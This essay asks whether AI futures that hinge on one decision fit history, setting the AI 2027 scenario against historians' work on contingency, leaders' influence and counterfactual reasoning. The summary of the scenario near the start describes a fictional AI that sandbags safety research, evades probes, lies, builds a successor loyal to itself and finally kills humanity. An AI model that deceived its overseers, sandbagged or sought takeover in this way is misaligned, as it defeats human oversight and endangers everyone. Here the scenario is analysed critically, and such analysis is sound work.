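# Do AI futures that turn on one decision fit how history works? Historians on contingency and turning points

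## What is a decisive-moment plot, and what does it assume about history?

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a story about the near future of artificial intelligence, told month by month from the middle of 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher, and his team at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, meant the story as a forecast. Its readers have included US Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Most of the story follows a single line of events, but it splits into two endings after a committee votes in October 2027. In one ending, humanity is dead by the end of 2030, while in the other, people are rich and preparing to settle space.

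A decisive-moment plot is a scenario in which one decision or event, controlled by a few people and over in a short time, settles the long-run outcome. Historians, philosophers of history and social scientists have argued for generations about whether the past contains such moments and how anyone could tell. Their arguments offer a way to test these plots, which can't yet be checked against what happens.

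### The vote of October 2027

The leading AI company in the story is the fictional OpenBrain. By the autumn of 2027, its newest system, Agent-4, does so much of the research that the whole project depends on it. Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning that training has left it with goals its developers didn't intend. OpenBrain's safety researchers have clues to this but no proof. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research, as if the system had been deliberately doing it badly. Probes of its internal activity keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover, but the probes also raise false alarms. The safety team writes a memo and asks the company to shelve Agent-4 and return to its weaker predecessor, Agent-3, which could help design a more transparent system. The executives hesitate because DeepCent, a fictional Chinese rival, is only two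 months behind.

In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, one American in five names AI as the country's most important problem, and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House was already nervous about the speed of progress and the power of a private company. It considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but drops the idea when employees protest. Instead, it extends its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of government officials and company leaders.

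The worried researchers ask this committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents say that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would lose the American lead, unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive feigns neutrality and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

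In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The company applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs but leave the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. In November the committee grants Agent-5 more autonomy, and the President rejects a Chinese offer of a treaty to pause. Two years later, the American and Chinese systems negotiate a joint successor, which both governments mistake for a peace settlement. In mid-2030 that successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones then kill the few survivors.

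In the slowdown ending, the committee votes, again 6–4, "to slow down and reassess". OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, brings in several dozen outside researchers, catches the isolated copies telling contradictory lies, and shuts the system down. It then builds a series of more transparent models, Safer-1 to Safer-4. The President transfers the computing power of rival American companies to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing rises from 20 to 50 per cent. Safer-4, a superintelligence (an AI far better than the best humans in every field), makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart. A small committee controls Safer-4 and, luckily, governs fairly well.

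The committee's ten votes split 6–4 for carrying on in one branch and 6–4 for slowing down in the other, so two members changing sides make the difference between extinction and survival. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fear of misalignment. But the leak and the backlash come before the fork, so both branches share them, and there is no earlier difference in the story to explain why the votes differ.

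The vote also settles less than a summary of the plot suggests. AI 2027 describes December 2027 in the race ending as "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future. People could therefore still have turned back for about two months after the vote, and the treaty was refused during that time.

### How the authors wrote it

The team wrote the race ending in chronological order, starting from the present and asking "what would happen next" for each period until they reached an end. Then they threw the draft away and started again, many times over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play out a situation as in a war game, and on comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the text to make it readable. In the web edition of *AI 2027*, the team gives predictive accuracy as its goal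 but notes that the story shows one of many possible futures. When they published, 2027 was the team's single most likely date for human-level AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors added the slowdown ending afterwards to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They note in a footnote that it was harder to write, because this time they were steering towards a good outcome from a difficult position. The two endings are therefore different kinds of evidence. The race ending is the team's best guess at what would happen, while the slowdown ending describes what they think would most plausibly have to happen for humans to stay in control. The matching tallies make the endings look like two equally likely results of one vote, but nothing in how the team worked supports that reading.

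The authors say they explored many other branches, and they invite readers to write their own. They do not recommend the slowdown ending as a road map, although they think slowing down is a better choice than racing. They also warn that their forecast is less certain after 2026, and they compare guessing the strategy of a system smarter than any human to predicting the chess moves of a much better player.

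The team's next big scenario, published in July 2026, also turns on a decision. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, the governments of the United States and China act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. Alexander, who wrote some of it but speaks only for himself in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), describes its "linchpin" as a joint system of AI regulation that an American president proposes and China accepts.

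### Four claims inside the plot

A reader who accepts a decisive-moment plot accepts four claims at once, and they need separate evidence.

*Sensitivity* is the claim that a different choice at that moment would have led to a different outcome. In AI 2027, two more votes for caution save humanity. *Concentration* is the claim that the outcome depended on a few people over a short time, here ten committee members in one month. *Persistence* is the claim that later events do not undo the effect of the choice. The committee's decision has to survive an election, an arms race and several new generations of AI. *Foreseeability* is the claim that people can identify the moment before it comes. AI 2027 does not present a committee vote in October 2027 as certain, but a story like this is most useful to readers who could recognise such a moment as it approaches.

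The outbreak of the First World War shows that the four need not go together. On 28 June 1914, in Sarajevo, the driver of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, took a wrong turning and stopped the car close to Gavrilo Princip, who shot the archduke dead. Within six weeks most of Europe's great powers were at war.

Suppose that the archduke would have lived if the driver had kept to the right road, and that no war would have come that summer. The outcome was then sensitive to one wrong turn. But it was not concentrated in that car, because the war also required an Austro-Hungarian ultimatum to Serbia, German backing for it, Russian mobilisation, and decisions in Paris and London. Nobody could have identified that street corner in advance, either. And if another Balkan crisis had brought on much the same war in 1916, the wrong turn would have made a difference for only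 two years, so the outcome would have been sensitive to it but the effect would not have persisted.

A decision can be concentrated in a few hands even when the outcome is not sensitive to what those people choose. Over a few weeks, perhaps a few dozen monarchs, ministers and generals gave the orders that started the war of August 1914, so that war depended on few people. But suppose the alliances and war plans of the time would soon have pushed any other few dozen into a general war. Then the larger outcome, a great European war in that decade, was not sensitive to what these particular men chose. Whether an outcome is sensitive therefore depends largely on how one describes it. Similarly, the Oversight Committee might decide whether OpenBrain uses Agent-4 this winter without deciding whether humans keep control of AI in the long run.

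The assumption of persistence can hold even if the other three are false. The First World War helped bring down the Habsburg, Romanov, Hohenzollern and Ottoman dynasties, and none of them has regained its throne. That is true whether the war was caused by a lost driver or by thirty years of rivalry.

Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum on 23 July and gave Serbia 48 hours to reply. Every great power soon knew the hour when the answer was due, so the moment was easy to foresee. But the ministers in Vienna had written the terms expecting Serbia to refuse, and most of them wanted a war. A more submissive answer might have changed very little.

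The full plot needs all four claims to be true, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being true and the four were independent, the chance of all four would be about 24 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, and the claims are surely not independent, but a convincing account of one claim can easily lead readers to accept the others. For example, it is quite believable that a small committee might decide whether a company goes on using an AI system, but that is not evidence of how long the decision would last.

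### Contingency, structure, turning points and counterfactuals

Historians call an outcome *contingent* when small changes in earlier events could have produced a different one. This is a looser idea than sensitivity, which concerns one named moment. The war of 1914 may have been contingent because some small change in the preceding years would have prevented it, even if no change to events in Sarajevo could have. The future of AI could likewise be contingent without depending on the decision at the center of a particular scenario.

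*Structure* means the slow-moving conditions, such as institutions, prices, geography and population, that limit what people can bring about. In AI 2027, many of these limits come from the rivalry between two great powers and the location of the world's chip factories. Structure still leaves room for contingency, because slow-moving conditions can leave a situation so finely balanced that a small push decides it. AI 2027 clearly describes something like this when it places a divided committee between a frightened public and a close rival.

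A *turning point* is an event after which, in somebody's account, a course of development changes direction. Whoever gives the account has to know, or claim to know, what came later. A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened if some past fact had been different. One example is the claim that if the driver had known the route, Austria-Hungary would have kept the peace that summer. The two endings of AI 2027 are related in the same way. Someone living in the race ending could describe the slowdown ending as what would have happened if two members had voted the other way.

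### A history written before the events

Disputes about the past bear on forecasts because a scenario of this kind is a history written before the events. Like a narrative history, it includes some events and omits others, presents the earlier ones as causes of the later ones, and builds the whole around a crisis. It is also narrated from a later date, as in the remark about December 2027, which only someone looking back could make.

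Scenario writers have no archive to consult. A historian of July 1914 can read telegrams and the minutes of ministerial councils to find out whether the men in the room had a real alternative, and historians still disagree about the answer. AI 2027 relies on trend lines, exercises and its writers' own judgement. It calls its undertaking "an impossible task", comparable to predicting the course of a third world war, but defends the attempt on the ground that concrete predictions bring neglected questions to light and let others check later who was right. That is a fair defence of writing scenarios, but it does not settle whether the future is likely to turn on a single decision. The past is the only large body of cases available for judging that.

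In an interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Luisa Rodriguez asks about the "decision point" that an American president would face in 2028 or 2029 (Rodriguez and Cox 2026). Kokotajlo compares Plan A in practice to the Second World War, when American and Soviet staffs who distrusted each other stayed in constant contact over who would do what and when. He expects hundreds of officials on each side to work like this, and doubts that the two countries would simply sign a big treaty and go home. On his description, the plan starts with the president's decision but depends on many people over a long time.

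## Do individual people and single decisions change history?

Philosophers and historians have long argued over whether one person can determine the course of history. The Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle took the extreme position in his 1840 London lectures, published in 1841 as *On Heroes, Hero-Worship, and the Heroic in History*. The history of the world, he wrote, "is but the biography of great men". His heroes included prophets and poets as well as rulers, from Muhammad and Dante to Cromwell and Napoleon. Carlyle knew the objection that such men are products of their time. He replied that many ages had needed a great man and gone to ruin because none came. He compared an ordinary age to dry fuel that needs lightning to set it alight.

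Herbert Spencer, the English philosopher and early sociologist, thought Carlyle should also have asked where great men come from. In *The Study of Sociology* (1873), he answered that a great man is the product of a particular people, with its own language, institutions and stock of knowledge: "Before he can re-make his society, his society must make him." He argued that Shakespeare could not have written his plays without the traditions of a civilised country, and that James Watt could not have made his inventions in a tribe that had no iron. Spencer allowed that a leader may be the immediate cause of a change, but he thought the chief causes lay in earlier generations.

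William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, accused Spencer of confusing the causes that produce a genius with the causes that decide his influence. In an 1880 essay, later reprinted as "Great Men and Their Environment", he borrowed the distinction from Darwin, who had separated the causes that produce a new variation in an animal from those that decide whether the variation survives. James argued that obscure accidents of physiology produce a genius, whom society then takes up or ignores. Social pressures did not require Shakespeare to be born at Stratford in 1564, he wrote, and if Shakespeare had died in infancy, no other mother in the town would have had to bear a duplicate. James also asked whether Britain would have had its imperial ideal if the young Robert Clive, who later conquered Bengal, had succeeded in shooting himself at Madras. He granted that a genius also has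 to suit his time, and that John Stuart Mill would have died unknown in the tenth century.

Spencer is surely right that nobody achieves much without what a society supplies. But individuals make no difference only if the society would have got the same thing from somebody else, and that doesn't follow from his point.

### Substitutes, orders and time scales

Georgi Plekhanov, a Russian Marxist, addressed this point in his 1898 essay on the role of the individual in history. Friedrich Engels had claimed a few years earlier that without Napoleon another man would have filled his place. Plekhanov argued that if a bullet had killed Bonaparte at the battle of Arcole in 1796, some other "good sword" would have turned up, because the people who had gained from the French Revolution would still have wanted a general to restore order. Sieyès, the politician who planned the coup of 1799, had first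 thought of General Joubert, who died in battle that summer. But once Napoleon had the post, he kept everyone else out of it, so nobody could see what the others might have done with it. Plekhanov called the resulting impression of Napoleon's unique power an optical illusion.

Plekhanov thought that individuals can alter the particular features of events, but that the growth of a society's productive forces fixes the general trend. He accepted that another general might have been more peaceable than Napoleon, and that the Bourbon kings might then never have returned. But a historian can always describe the trend so broadly that no individual could have altered it. Millions of people died in the Napoleonic wars, and most of us would say that a general who avoided those wars had changed history, even if the French middle class became dominant either way.

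Tolstoy attacked a different assumption, that a ruler's order causes what follows it. In the second epilogue to *War and Peace* (1869), he pointed out that Napoleon spent years ordering an invasion of England that never happened, yet invaded Russia, which he had wanted as an ally. Rulers give countless orders, he argued, and people forget those that came to nothing and mistake the few that matched events for their causes. He compared an army to a cone, with the many soldiers who do the fighting at the base and the commander, who only gives orders, at the tip. He concluded that an event depends on everyone who takes part in it, and that a past action looks freer to us the more recent it is and the less we know of its causes.

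Tolstoy's argument is a serious objection to any claim that influence over history is concentrated in a few people or decisions. Napoleon's order was certainly not enough to bring an army to Moscow. But the argument doesn't rule out that the order was necessary, and half a million men very probably would not have invaded Russia in 1812 without one.

The French historian Fernand Braudel thought the answer depended on the length of time under study. He divided *The Mediterranean and the Mediterranean World in the Age of Philip II* (1949) into three parts. The first covers people's relation to their surroundings, such as mountains, sea and climate, which hardly changes. The second covers economies, states and societies, which change over decades or centuries. Only the third covers battles, treaties and the decisions of princes, which Braudel likened to foam on the tide. Near the end of the book,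 he judged that Philip II's death in 1598 was not a great event in Mediterranean history.

Braudel's scheme is a good test of whether a decision's effects persist, because a decision can matter enormously for ten years and leave no trace after two hundred. But by comparing events to foam, he assumes that short events never change the slower levels of history. The first voyage of Columbus took a few months and opened the way for diseases that depopulated much of the Americas, which is a change on Braudel's slowest scale. This lasting effect did not depend much on Columbus himself. A Portuguese fleet bound for India reached Brazil in 1500, so Europeans would probably have made the crossing within a decade or so without him.

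### Eventful and event-making people

In *The Hero in History* (1943), the American philosopher Sidney Hook tried to define more precisely when a person has changed history. He called a person *eventful* if later developments would have taken a very different course without their action. An *event-making* person also changes the course of events, but does so through unusual intelligence, will or character rather than by accident of position.

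The boy in the Dutch legend who puts his finger in the leaking dike is what Hook called an eventful person. He saves a town, but almost anyone passing by could have done the same. An event-making person also faces a choice between possible outcomes, but helps to create that choice and then makes the outcome he prefers more likely. Hook's main example was Lenin. When Lenin returned to Russia in April 1917, many leading Bolsheviks were willing to tolerate the Provisional Government. He talked the party out of that position, and in October he pushed it into an uprising that some of his closest colleagues opposed. Hook concluded that the October Revolution would not have happened without Lenin.

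In these terms, the two committee members whose votes separate the endings of AI 2027 are eventful, because anyone in their seats could have cast the same votes. The whistleblower who leaks the memo is somewhat closer to event-making, since without the leak there might have been no such committee and no vote.

The distinction also affects what people can foresee. They can often tell in advance which office will have to make a decision, but they can hardly predict that someone like Lenin will arrive and force one. Hook concluded that a democracy should be on its guard against event-making people because they are so good at getting their way against the majority.

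### When chance removes a leader

Hook could not observe how 1917 would have gone without Lenin. Since then, economists have looked for large numbers of cases in which a country lost its leader by chance. Simply comparing countries under good and bad leaders proves little, because the state of a country affects who governs it. For example, voters tend to remove governments during recessions, and coups are rarer during booms.

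Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, got round this by studying deaths in office. Their list covers 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Leaving aside killings during coups, 105 of these leaders died in office. Jones and Olken dropped 28 assassinations, since a country's troubles may lead to an assassination, and kept 65 natural deaths and 12 accidents, whose timing doesn't depend on the economy. Gaps in the data and deaths that fell too close together reduced these 77 deaths to 57 cases.

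They compared growth in income per person over the five years before each death with growth over the five years after, leaving out the year of the death because of the upheaval it might cause. They then tested whether growth changed by more than it ordinarily does, in either direction. The death of a good leader should lower growth and the death of a bad one should raise it, so the effects could cancel out in an average, and the average change across the 57 cases was almost zero.

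If leaders make no difference, the variance of these changes should match the ordinary variance, and the ratio between the two, which Jones and Olken call J, should be 1. They found 1.31. Provided that one leader's quality has no connection with the next one's, the effect θ of a leader who is one standard deviation (a typical distance) better than average then follows from a short formula:

θ² = (J − 1) × σ² / T

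Here σ is the usual variation in annual growth, about 6 percentage points, and T is the five years. The effect is about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, which would leave a country about 16 per cent richer if it lasted for ten years. The statistical support is decent but not overwhelming. If leaders made no difference, chance would produce a result this strong about 6 per cent of the time on one test and about 2 per cent of the time on the other. As a check, the comparison was moved back five or six years, to dates when no leader had died, and the tests found nothing unusual.

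In some cases, growth changed sharply after a leader died. China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao, from the start of the data until his death in 1976, and by 5.9 per cent a year afterwards. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 per cent a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986.

Nearly all of the effect comes from autocracies. Among 29 autocrats, a leader one standard deviation better than average raised annual economic growth by about 2.1 percentage points. For 22 democratic leaders, J was 1.0, the value expected if it made no difference who was in charge. Among the autocrats, Jones and Olken found very strong effects where there were no political parties and no detectable effects where there were some, although the group without parties contains only nine deaths. They see their results as closest to the view of the German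 sociologist Max Weber, who thought that a leader's personality can affect events where neither a bureaucracy nor tradition constrains the leader.

### Assassins and kings

Assassinations alone make a poor natural experiment, but whether an attempt succeeds is often a matter of luck, so successful attempts can be compared with failed ones. On 8 November 1939, Hitler left a Munich beer hall about thirteen minutes before a bomb exploded beside where he had been speaking. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) compares 59 successful attempts on the lives of national leaders between 1875 and 2004 with 239 failed ones. A move towards democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat was killed than after an attempt on an autocrat failed. Killing democratic leaders had no comparable effect on institutions.

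The results on war are more mixed. Successful assassinations tended to make small conflicts worse, and there was weaker evidence that they ended large wars sooner. An autocrat who survives an attempt may also tighten his grip, so part of the 13-point difference could come from what survivors did rather than from the effects of the deaths.

Both studies concern modern states, while the great-man debate was mostly about kings and conquerors. Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025), in *History's Masters*, found a source of chance in European royal marriage customs between about 1000 and 1800. Families married their cousins and nieces for generations without knowing what this did to their children, and the crown passed to the next in line regardless of ability. Charles II of Spain, who reigned from 1665 to 1700, was the son of an uncle and his niece, and earlier intermarriages made him as inbred as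 the child of siblings. He couldn't speak until he was four or walk until he was eight. Charles III, who came to the throne in 1759, was much less inbred and was among the most successful rulers of his day.

The ratings of 339 monarchs from 13 states come from the American biologist Frederick Adams Woods, who published them in 1913. Woods graded each ruler's intellect and each reign's success from historians' accounts. The obvious weakness is that a historian who knows a reign went well may think better of the king. To address this, Ottinger and Voigtländer used only the part of a ruler's ability that inbreeding predicts, and they added changes in territory and urban population as outcomes that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Woods believed that marriage within successful dynasties bred better rulers, so any bias on his part should have worked against their result.

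A ruler one standard deviation abler than average enlarged the state's territory by about 16 per cent and its urban population by about 14 per cent. Abler kings fought fewer foreign wars and won more of their battles. Where a parliament or similar body placed substantial limits on the monarch, however, ability made almost no difference. In England, the link between a monarch's ability and the state's performance is strong before 1600 but disappears in the following century, which included the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution. Ottinger and Voigtländer acknowledge that the statistical evidence for the general result on constraints is weaker than for their other results. Hereditary monarchy is also close to the best case for finding that leaders matter, because it did not keep incapable heirs off the throne, whereas a system that screens its leaders will produce a narrower range of ability.

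### How much of it is luck?

Data can seem to show that leaders made a difference even when they didn't. In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) studied large American cities and shuffled the order in which each city's mayors had served, so that the names no longer matched the years. The shuffled mayors seemed to explain 61 per cent of the variation in employment. Booms and slumps last for several years, so a mayor whose term falls within one seems to have caused it.

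Berry and Fowler's own test builds on this trick. They measure how well the real sequence of leaders fits the record, shuffle the leaders' terms a thousand times, and count how often a shuffled sequence fits as well or better. For national leaders and economic growth between 1876 and 2010, only three shuffles in a thousand did. The test was meant to guard against mistaking luck for leadership, and its results largely confirm Jones and Olken's. Berry and Fowler estimate that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 percentage points of growth, almost the same figure as Jones and Olken's. They found little sign of an effect in countries that had always been democracies.

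Berry and Fowler attribute about 24 per cent of the variation in growth within countries to leaders. That figure is a ratio of standard deviations, 1.5 points for leaders against 6 points in total. Variation is usually divided up by variance, which squares the ratio and reduces the leaders' share from a quarter to a sixteenth, or about 6 per cent. Most of the year-to-year variation in a country's growth has nothing to do with who leads it.

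The other results vary with the kind of leader and the outcome. American state governors had no detectable effect on income or employment, but did affect state revenue and property crime. Mayors affected none of the outcomes tested. Berry and Fowler found little evidence that chief executives influence their firms' performance, but clear evidence that sports coaches influence their teams' results.

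None of this shows which leaders mattered. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate the contribution of every national leader since 1950. Of about 650 who served for at least three years and had complete data, they could distinguish only about 45 from a leader with no effect. They estimated the best contribution for Seretse Khama, the first president of Botswana, and the worst for Raoul Cédras, a now little-known Haitian general whose coup led to crippling sanctions.

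The number is so small because a leader's effect on growth is hard to separate from everything else that affects it. In Easterly and Pennings's simulations, the true effects of leaders have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, while the random noise in a single year's growth has one of 5. Averaging over a four-year term reduces the noise only to 2.5 points, which is still well above 1.5. Longer terms reduce it further, but when a ruler stays for thirty years, it is hard to distinguish the ruler's effect from the country's. Average growth during a leader's time in office is therefore a worse guide to that leader's contribution than assuming that all leaders are the same.

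Easterly and Pennings agree that autocrats' effects on economic growth vary more than those of democratic leaders, but growth in autocracies is also more erratic, so the effects of individual autocrats are no easier to identify. The data usually can't support a confident claim that a particular strongman made his country rich.

### When do individuals matter?

The most consistent finding in the statistical work is that individuals matter more where fewer people can stop them. Plekhanov made a similar point in 1898, writing that a person's character affects a society's development only where, when and to the extent that social relations allow it. This view is a better general answer than Carlyle's or Tolstoy's, and it changes the question from one about human nature to one about institutions, which people can ask about a particular government or company.

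Constraints may have this effect for at least two reasons, which the studies can't yet separate. Parliaments, courts and parties may block what an unusual leader wants to do. Or, as Berry and Fowler suggest, democracies may choose more consistently capable people, so that replacing one with another changes little. In that case, a democratic leader could be extremely important without having a measurable effect in the data, as long as the likely successor would have been about as good.

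Constraints also vary with the kind of decision. A president who can't change the growth rate may still be free to order an air strike. In the US Congress, which has many checks, Fowler (2026) finds in *Do party leaders influence roll-call voting in congress?* that when a party replaces a fairly moderate leader with a more extreme one, its ordinary members start to cast more extreme votes. Economic growth is the sum of millions of people's choices and is probably among the hardest things for one person to change. Jones and Olken note that growth is quite a demanding test of whether leaders matter, which makes their positive result more impressive. For the same reason, the lack of an effect on growth in democracies is weak evidence about decisions that a democratic leader can take alone.

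These averages have a more basic limit as evidence about decisive moments, because they compare leaders rather than decisions. A leader makes thousands of choices in five years, and a change in growth after a death could come from one of them or from the gradual effect of them all. The case that history depends on who governs is therefore much stronger than the case that it depends on any single vote or order. The main comparisons also cover only five years on each side of a death, so they barely test whether the effects last for generations.

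This method can also miss rare events. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after leaders' deaths, but warned that wars may be too uncommon for their sample to show one. Suppose, for illustration, that one change of leader in a thousand altered the course of a century. A sample of 57 deaths would have about a 6 per cent chance of including such a case, and that case would be just one data point among 57. A few moments could therefore be decisive even if average effects were modest.

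The same averages are as compatible with history having no decisive moments as with it having some, so they give little support for believing in such moments. The studies do give a reason to look closely at situations where a few people can act without anyone else's consent. But to show that a particular decision in such a situation was decisive, someone still has to work out what would have happened if it had gone the other way.

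## How can a claim about what might have happened be tested?

Calling a decision decisive implies that events would have gone differently if someone had decided otherwise. There are no records of what would have happened, and historians have long disagreed about whether such claims belong in serious history.

The German historian Eduard Meyer wanted to do without claims about what might have happened. In a book on historical method, he wrote that Prussia's war against Austria in 1866 resulted from Bismarck's decision, and that other people would have decided differently. But he added that whether the war would then have happened anyway was an unanswerable and superfluous question.

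Max Weber replied in a 1906 essay, translated in *The Methodology of the Social Sciences* (1949), that Meyer had already answered a question of this kind. In March 1848, two shots outside the royal castle in Berlin set off street fighting. Meyer thought it didn't matter who had fired them, because any accident would have started the fighting. That is a judgement about what would have happened without the shots. Weber argued that historians have to make such judgements when they call some causes important and others trivial, whether or not they write them down.

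Weber described how historians make such claims. They pick one of the countless facts that preceded an event and imagine it absent or altered. They then use what they know about the rest of the situation, and about how people generally behave, to work out what they would expect to follow. Weber called the result a judgement of "objective possibility", meaning that it rests on knowledge. In everyday speech, "possible" often expresses ignorance instead, as when someone who doesn't know whether a train has passed says that it possibly has.

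His main example was the battle of Marathon in 490 BC, where the Athenians defeated a Persian army. Meyer believed that a Persian victory could have turned Greece towards a culture dominated by religion. He had some evidence for this, since Greece already had oracles and mystery cults, and the Persians used national religions to rule other peoples, such as the Jews. Weber accepted the argument but restated its conclusion. He held that a Persian victory would have favoured such a culture, but that nobody could show it must have produced one.

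In modern notation, which Weber didn't use, the difference that a decision D makes to an outcome E in a general situation K is

P(E | K with D) − P(E | K without D)

where P is a probability. For the Berlin shots, Meyer thought that both terms were close to 1, so the shots made almost no difference. For Bismarck's decision, he must have thought that the second term was much lower. The documents of 1866 can tell us a lot about the first term, but the second always depends on general knowledge as well. Weber doubted that historians could put numbers on such chances, because they can't rerun an event as they can throw a loaded die again and again, but he thought they could often say which of two outcomes the circumstances favoured more.

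Weber called an outcome *adequately* caused if the general situation would have produced it in most of the ways the remaining details could have turned out. He called the causation *chance* if the outcome also needed something particular that the situation did not make likely. A story that turns on one decisive moment therefore usually implies chance causation, and anyone who says the same thing would have happened sooner or later is claiming adequate causation.

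### The quarrel over might-have-beens

In *What Is History?* (1961), the British historian E. H. Carr dismissed speculation about what might have been as a parlour game. He noticed that people played it with the Russian Revolution, whose losers were still alive and resentful, but not with the Norman Conquest. Jack Levy, an American political scientist, divides Carr's complaint into three parts in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (Levy, 2015): writers of counterfactuals choose their starting points arbitrarily, speculate about what follows, and reach conclusions that suit them.

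Carr also thought historians should focus on causes that apply beyond a single case. He imagined a man called Robinson who is crossing the road to buy cigarettes when a driver who has been drinking comes round a blind corner in a car with bad brakes and kills him. Robinson would have lived if he hadn't smoked. But Carr thought it absurd to blame smoking, because drink, bad brakes and blind corners cause accidents in general and we can do something about them.

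Carr's reasoning is sensible for road safety, but it still depends on counterfactuals. Saying that the brakes caused Robinson's death implies that he would probably have survived with better ones. Carr wrote that the study of history is a study of causes, and the historian Hugh Trevor-Roper objected that nobody could study causes without considering the alternatives. Carr's argument does show that a true counterfactual may teach us nothing general, but we still have to consider small accidents if we want to know how often large outcomes depend on them.

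Niall Ferguson, a Scottish historian, tried to make the choice of alternatives less arbitrary. In *Virtual History* (1997), he proposed that historians should consider only alternatives that written records show people considered at the time. This rule is useful for studying decisions by a cabinet or a general staff, because their papers often include the options they rejected. Levy finds the demand for written evidence too strict, since people don't write everything down and records get lost. The historian Paul Schroeder thought that historians should also examine options that decision-makers overlooked. The rule can't cover pure accidents, such as the wrong turn by Franz Ferdinand's driver in June 1914, because nobody at the time weighed what would happen if he took the right road.

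Richard Evans, a British historian of Germany, made the most sustained attack on counterfactual history in *Altered Pasts* (2013). He found wishful thinking throughout the genre, mostly on the political right, and complained that its writers reduced complicated events to a single cause. He also pointed out that those who invoke chance to argue against determinism then describe the consequences of their one change as if each had to follow from the last.

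Ferguson's best-known counterfactual is a fair test of these criticisms. As Goertz and Levy (2005) recount in *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies*, he argued that if Britain had stayed out of the war in 1914, Germany would have won a limited victory on the Continent and settled for a European federation under its leadership. In his view, Europe would then probably have avoided the Bolshevik Revolution and the Second World War. The starting point easily passes Ferguson's own test, because most of the British cabinet opposed intervention until the first days of August. The rest is much weaker because it requires a German victory, moderate German peace terms, no similar revolution in Russia, and no comparable dictator later. If there were six such steps, each with an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all six happening would be about 26 per cent.

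Evans is right about long chains, but his objection is a reason to keep counterfactuals short rather than give them up. A writer's political motive doesn't show that the conclusion is false, either. Careful counterfactuals often suggest that little would have changed. Levy cites Frank Harvey, who asked what would have happened if Al Gore had won the 2000 American presidential election. Harvey examined Gore's beliefs, his probable advisers, public opinion and the faulty intelligence on Iraq, and concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war in Iraq too. Other scholars dispute this, and they can use the same evidence to challenge his conclusion.

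### Rules for a good counterfactual

In their edited volume *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin offered six criteria for judging counterfactuals. Levy later reorganised and extended them.

A counterfactual should state exactly what changes, what follows, and how the change leads to it. "Without Hitler, history would have been different" is too vague to dispute. But too much detail is also a problem, because each added detail makes the story less probable.

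The imagined change should be as small as possible, a rule Tetlock and Belkin call the minimal rewrite of history. A few hundred more valid ballots in Florida would have made Gore president while leaving almost everything else in the United States as it was. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 would have required decades of different Russian history, and nobody could then say whether democracy or something else in that history had prevented the Cold War. The rule limits only the initial change, which may still have enormous effects. Levy adds that having leaders choose a different option counts as a small change if they missed it because the flow of information was accidentally interrupted, but usually not if they rejected it as too expensive. In that case, their resources or aims would also have had to be different.

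The facts that the writer supposes must also be compatible with one another, a requirement the philosopher Nelson Goodman called *cotenability*. The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated how the American economy would have grown without railways. He supposed that other transport would have replaced them, including more canals and earlier motor cars. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that supposing earlier motor cars conflicts with removing railways, because a country with the technology to build cars would also have had the technology to build railways.

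Finally, the step from the change to its consequences should rest on known regularities, which must also hold in other cases. Otherwise a writer can invent a rule to fit the story. For example, the studies of leaders who died by chance found that replacing an autocrat tends to matter more than replacing a democratic leader. Levy admits that international politics has few regularities as firm as those of natural science, so historians often have to rely on weaker ones that hold only under certain conditions.

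He also recommends keeping the consequences close in time to the change and testing every counterfactual against a rival one. The rival is important because people rarely look for weaknesses in a story they like, and experiments have found the same habit in experts.

### Would history have returned to its old course?

Even if a change would have altered the next few months, later events might have cancelled its effect. In February 1965, the Vietcong attacked an American base at Pleiku, and the United States began to escalate the war in Vietnam soon afterwards. McGeorge Bundy, then the president's national security adviser, later said that Pleikus were like streetcars, because if you missed one, another would soon come along. If he was right, the attack affected when the Americans escalated, but they would have escalated without it.

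Scholars call a claim of this kind a *second-order counterfactual*. The first-order counterfactual removes the attack at Pleiku, and the second-order one adds a later event that brings history back towards its old course. *Unmaking the West* (2006), which Tetlock edited with the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow and the historian Geoffrey Parker, makes much use of the idea. In one chapter, Holger Herwig imagines that Hitler wins his war in the East, and argues that Germany would still have lost the Second World War because the United States would have built the atomic bomb.

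History can return to its course through another accident or someone's deliberate effort. If the Vietcong had not attacked Pleiku, they might have attacked a different base. But American officials who wanted to escalate could also have provoked an incident or exaggerated a minor one. Levy asks anyone who writes a counterfactual to allow for both possibilities.

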